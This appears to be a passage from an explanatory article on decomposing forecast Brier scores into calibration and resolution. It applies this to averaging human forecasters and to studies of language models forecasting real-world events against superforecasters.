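If several forecasters have the same information and independent noise, averaging their forecasts cancels some of the noise, which improves resolution and reduces overconfidence. If they have different information, the average tends to be too cautious, even if each forecaster is calibrated.

In the earlier example, forecasters A and B are both calibrated and make independent mistakes. A says 90% or 10%, and B says 80% or 20%. When A says 90% and B says 80%, their average is 85%, but it rains 97% of the time.

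| Forecasts | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| B | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Average of A and B | 0.016 | 0.075 | 0.091 |
| Average, relabelled with C | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

The average has a lower refinement error than either forecaster, but its probabilities are too cautious, so its total error is slightly higher than A's. Relabelling recovers the whole benefit. Averaging can also lose information, since forecasts of 90% and 10% have the same average as two forecasts of 50%.

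Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, measured how averaging affected the Good Judgment Project's forecasts. For untrained individuals 30 days before a question was settled, averaging lowered the expected Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but raised it by 0.02 by adding bias and losing information, a net improvement of about 0.05. The bias arises because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so noise tends to pull extreme forecasts towards the middle. Converting each probability p to Φ⁻¹(p) before averaging, then converting the result back, largely avoided this bias.

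Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, reduced bias and noise and increased information. In the year that allowed a fair comparison, they increased information more than any of the statistical methods that didn't use past results. Simply averaging superforecasters' forecasts worked about as well as more complicated methods, except shortly before a question was settled. Satopää and colleagues infer that most disagreements among superforecasters were noise.

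They also recalibrated the averages with a straight line on the Φ⁻¹ scale, fitted to other questions. In their most elaborate method, this step accounted for nearly all the reduction in bias and most of the gain in information. But a line with a positive slope relabels the probabilities one-to-one, so it can't increase resolution even when it increases the model's "information". The averages already separated the events as well as the recalibrated forecasts did, but their probabilities were too cautious.

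### Language models on real questions

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, drawing mostly on news articles and company forecasts. An AI agent searched the web for evidence on each question, and a model then gave a probability. The researchers used ten bins to split the Brier scores into components, including resolution, which they call "refinement".

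| Model giving the forecast | Model doing the research | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 | 37% |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 | 26% |

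The models differed mainly in resolution, which accounts for about 70% of the gap between the first and last rows. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini despite slightly worse calibration. The first three models worked from the same research, so their differences in resolution came from how they used the evidence, not from finding more of it.

Every model's forecasts were too high on average, at between 37% and 42%, when only 29% of the events happened. This bias alone accounts for at least 0.006 of each model's calibration error, and a simple correction could remove it.

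Bosse and colleagues then had GPT-5 research and forecast three to five related subquestions for each of 500 questions, and gave the results to Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, which they present as evidence that extra research improves forecasts. The improvement came entirely from calibration error, which fell from 0.026 to 0.008. Resolution also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083, so the model got no better at telling events apart, though 500 questions are too few to show that it got worse.

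In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search for information. They publish the full split only for Claude Opus, comparing events up to the end of 2024, which it could have learned about in training, with events from mid-2025 onwards.

| Events | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty |
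|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2024 | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 |
| From mid-2025 | 0.193 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 |

The total score was better on the later events, despite lower resolution, because calibration had improved and the later questions had less uncertainty to begin with. Opus removed about 21% of the uncertainty on the earlier events and 16% on the later ones.

For the other models, we know only the difference between resolution and calibration error, which is the improvement over always forecasting the base rate. On the later events, the difference was 0.033 for Claude Opus 4.1, so its resolution was at least 0.033. The difference was −0.018 for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, which therefore did worse than the base rate, but it may still have had useful resolution that was outweighed by its poor calibration.

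The four Claude models tended to do badly on the same later questions, with an average correlation of 0.75 between their squared errors. Shared mistakes would limit the benefit of averaging their forecasts, though some of the correlation may arise because some questions were harder than others. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) tests combinations of weaker language models but measures them by Brier score and ECE, so the effect of combining them on resolution is unknown.

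Sample size also matters in these comparisons. *Foresight Arena* (2026) uses ten bins to decompose the scores of AI agents that made 350 predictions each. With that many predictions spread evenly over the bins and a base rate of 50%, an agent whose predictions were unrelated to the outcomes would appear to have a resolution of about 0.006, which is two-thirds of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini.

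### Language models and people

Neither Bosse and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compared the models with people on the same questions. The direct comparisons below give only total scores. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes Brier scores from 2024 on a continuously updated benchmark: 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public, and 0.122 to 0.136 for leading language models. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that a later AI system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but its resolution relative to theirs is unknown.

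Overall Brier scores also need to be compared with care. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that experts hired by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, did far better than OpenAI's o3 model, based on the experts' median Brier score of 0.0225 over 157 questions and o3's score of 0.1352. The experts' mean score was 0.1573, which is worse than o3's score, although they answered only a subset of the model's questions.

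*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that language models lag behind superforecasters mainly in calibration rather than in "raw forecasting ability". It reports a Brier score of 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 prediction-market questions, and quotes typical Brier scores of 0.15 to 0.20 and ECEs of 3% to 5% for superforecasters. The superforecasters' figures come from other questions, which may have been easier. Supporting the argument would require comparing the resolution of models and superforecasters on the same questions.

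*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and log loss. If researchers report calibration error as the average squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, readers can subtract it from the Brier score to get refinement error. Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average absolute gap, so its square is only a lower bound on the average squared gap. With a Brier score of 0.15 and an ECE of 10%, refinement error is at most 0.14 but could be much lower.
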